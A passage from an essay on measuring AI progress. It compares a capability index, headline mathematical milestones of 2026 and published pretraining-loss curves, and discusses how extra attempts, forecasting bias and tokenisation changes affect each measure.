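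The date of a milestone also depends on how many tries the model gets. When success is this unlikely, the number of tries needed for one expected success is about $e^{0.1g}$, where $g$ is the gap in points. With ten times as many tries, the model can be expected to solve a problem 23 points harder, a gain equal to about 20 months of progress at the index's rate. A company could therefore produce a series of impressive firsts by spending ten times as much on running the model it already has.

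Milestones can come in bursts even if effort stays the same. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems, each 69 points above the best model on an index, and the best model tries each one once a year while gaining 14 points annually. It should solve about one problem in the first year, four in the second and 16 in the third. The number solved each year roughly quadruples, even though the index rises steadily. Real problems differ in difficulty, which would spread the successes out, while a new technique that works on several problems would bunch them together.

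The formula assumes that tries are independent, but in the repeated runs on FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra kept failing most of the conjectures it had failed once. The thousandth try at one problem therefore probably adds much less than the formula suggests. The tries also have to be easy to check, or nobody would find the one correct answer among 999 wrong ones. In mathematics, Lean checks the answers, which is probably one reason so many of the milestones of 2026 were proofs.

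### What the two showed in 2026

The index and the milestones gave very different impressions of the same year.

| 2026 | Milestone | Highest index value of a released model |
|---|---|---|
| January | Erdős problem #281 | 155 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| May | unit distance conjecture | 162 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| July | Jacobian conjecture | 162 (Claude Fable 5) |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

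In January, AI was solving problems that few people outside number theory had heard of, and by November it had helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. The index rose by 19 points between the release of GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and that of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 21 points a year. That is 1.5 times the trend rate, but a much smaller change than the headlines would suggest.

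Even the excess over the trend is uncertain. The line that Epoch AI fitted to records up to June implied about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174, so the record of 174 was at the top of the expected range. Between June and mid-November, the index rose at about 28 points a year, twice the trend. But no model had beaten June's record when Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September. The best value was then more than two points below the line, so part of the autumn's rise only brought the index back to the trend.

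The Jacobian conjecture was disproved during that flat summer by a counterexample found with a model that had been public for weeks, as one would expect from the first-success example. The amount of effort also grew during the year, from a few enthusiasts prompting a chatbot in January to OpenAI's 10,000 agents in September and its 4,000 problems in October. The burst of milestones came from both better models and many more attempts, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed.

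The milestones did provide some information that the index lacked. OpenAI's unit distance proof and Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm came from internal models, which had no public index value at the time. Anyone who followed only the index would not have learned what such models could do until the companies released them or their successors.

### Milestones as forecasting targets

A forecaster who names a milestone and a date can't easily change what counts as success afterwards. In early 2022 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky compared their odds that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. If the gold-level scores of July 2025 count, the result favours Yudkowsky by only about two to one. A single toss that comes up heads is equally strong evidence that a coin has two heads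 rather than being fair. It would take many such forecasts to show whose view of AI's speed was better.

Other forecasts were too vague to score. In July 2025 Daniel Litt saw no clear sign that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof came 16 months later. His view was reasonable, given how poorly public models did on that summer's Olympiad problems. But he gave no date or probability, and people can dispute whether he meant to include a proof guided by a leading mathematician. Tao did give a date when he speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and he was off by 24 years.

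These people all expected the milestones later than they came, as did the expert forecasters who gave a 10% chance of another Millennium problem being solved in 2026. Progress may have been faster than they thought. They may also have imagined an AI that was generally good enough to prove such results, when one success in many tries was enough. In the invented example, that mistake alone accounts for five years of the gap.

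The comparison is biased, though, because people look up old forecasts of a milestone when the milestone happens. Forecasts of things that failed to happen get less attention, and some greatly overestimated progress. Naam calculates, for example, that the scenario *AI 2027* implied task lengths more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google measured internally.

Trend lines are easier to check against results. Epoch AI's trend line missed the November record by six points, or about five months of progress, and every new model tests it again. But the line can't be used to predict which problems a model that scores 174 will solve. Someone who had correctly predicted the index's value for November would still not have known that the Riemann hypothesis was about to be solved.

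### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that needs neither tasks nor milestones. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one token at a time. Its loss on a text of $N$ tokens is the average surprise at what comes next:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gave that token a 50% probability would have a loss of 0.69. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this training and that other techniques mainly make use of it. He released the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of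 their training.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability given to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

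Loss has advantages over scores and milestones as a measure of speed. It gives partial credit on every token, so it doesn't bunch up at a full score as exam results do, and making more attempts doesn't improve it. Its unit is exact but doesn't measure ability, because nobody knows whether a fall of 0.1 is worth more to a programmer at one level of loss than at another. The abrupt break in February is therefore more informative than the sevenfold figure.

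Loss also misses much of what makes models better. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index (Epoch AI's September values are 129 and 147). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. The index rose by 27 points between those two models, so anyone watching only the loss would have missed one of the fastest periods of progress on record.

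*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by Vladimir Ivanov, estimates how much of the progress in models that anyone can download happens outside pretraining. Among reasoning models with the same loss, index scores rose 52% as fast as the record for all such models, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress would therefore not show up in the loss. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading closed models.

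In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. OpenAI's loss had a sharp break, but the index had no clear one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR hypothesised that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. The hypothesis appears in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

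The break may also be a quirk of the data or of OpenAI's history. Mowshowitz mentions concerns that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. Such a backlog would produce a steep fall in losses without any lasting change in the speed of research. If gw is right, the losses of OpenAI's next few models should fall more slowly again as the backlog runs out.
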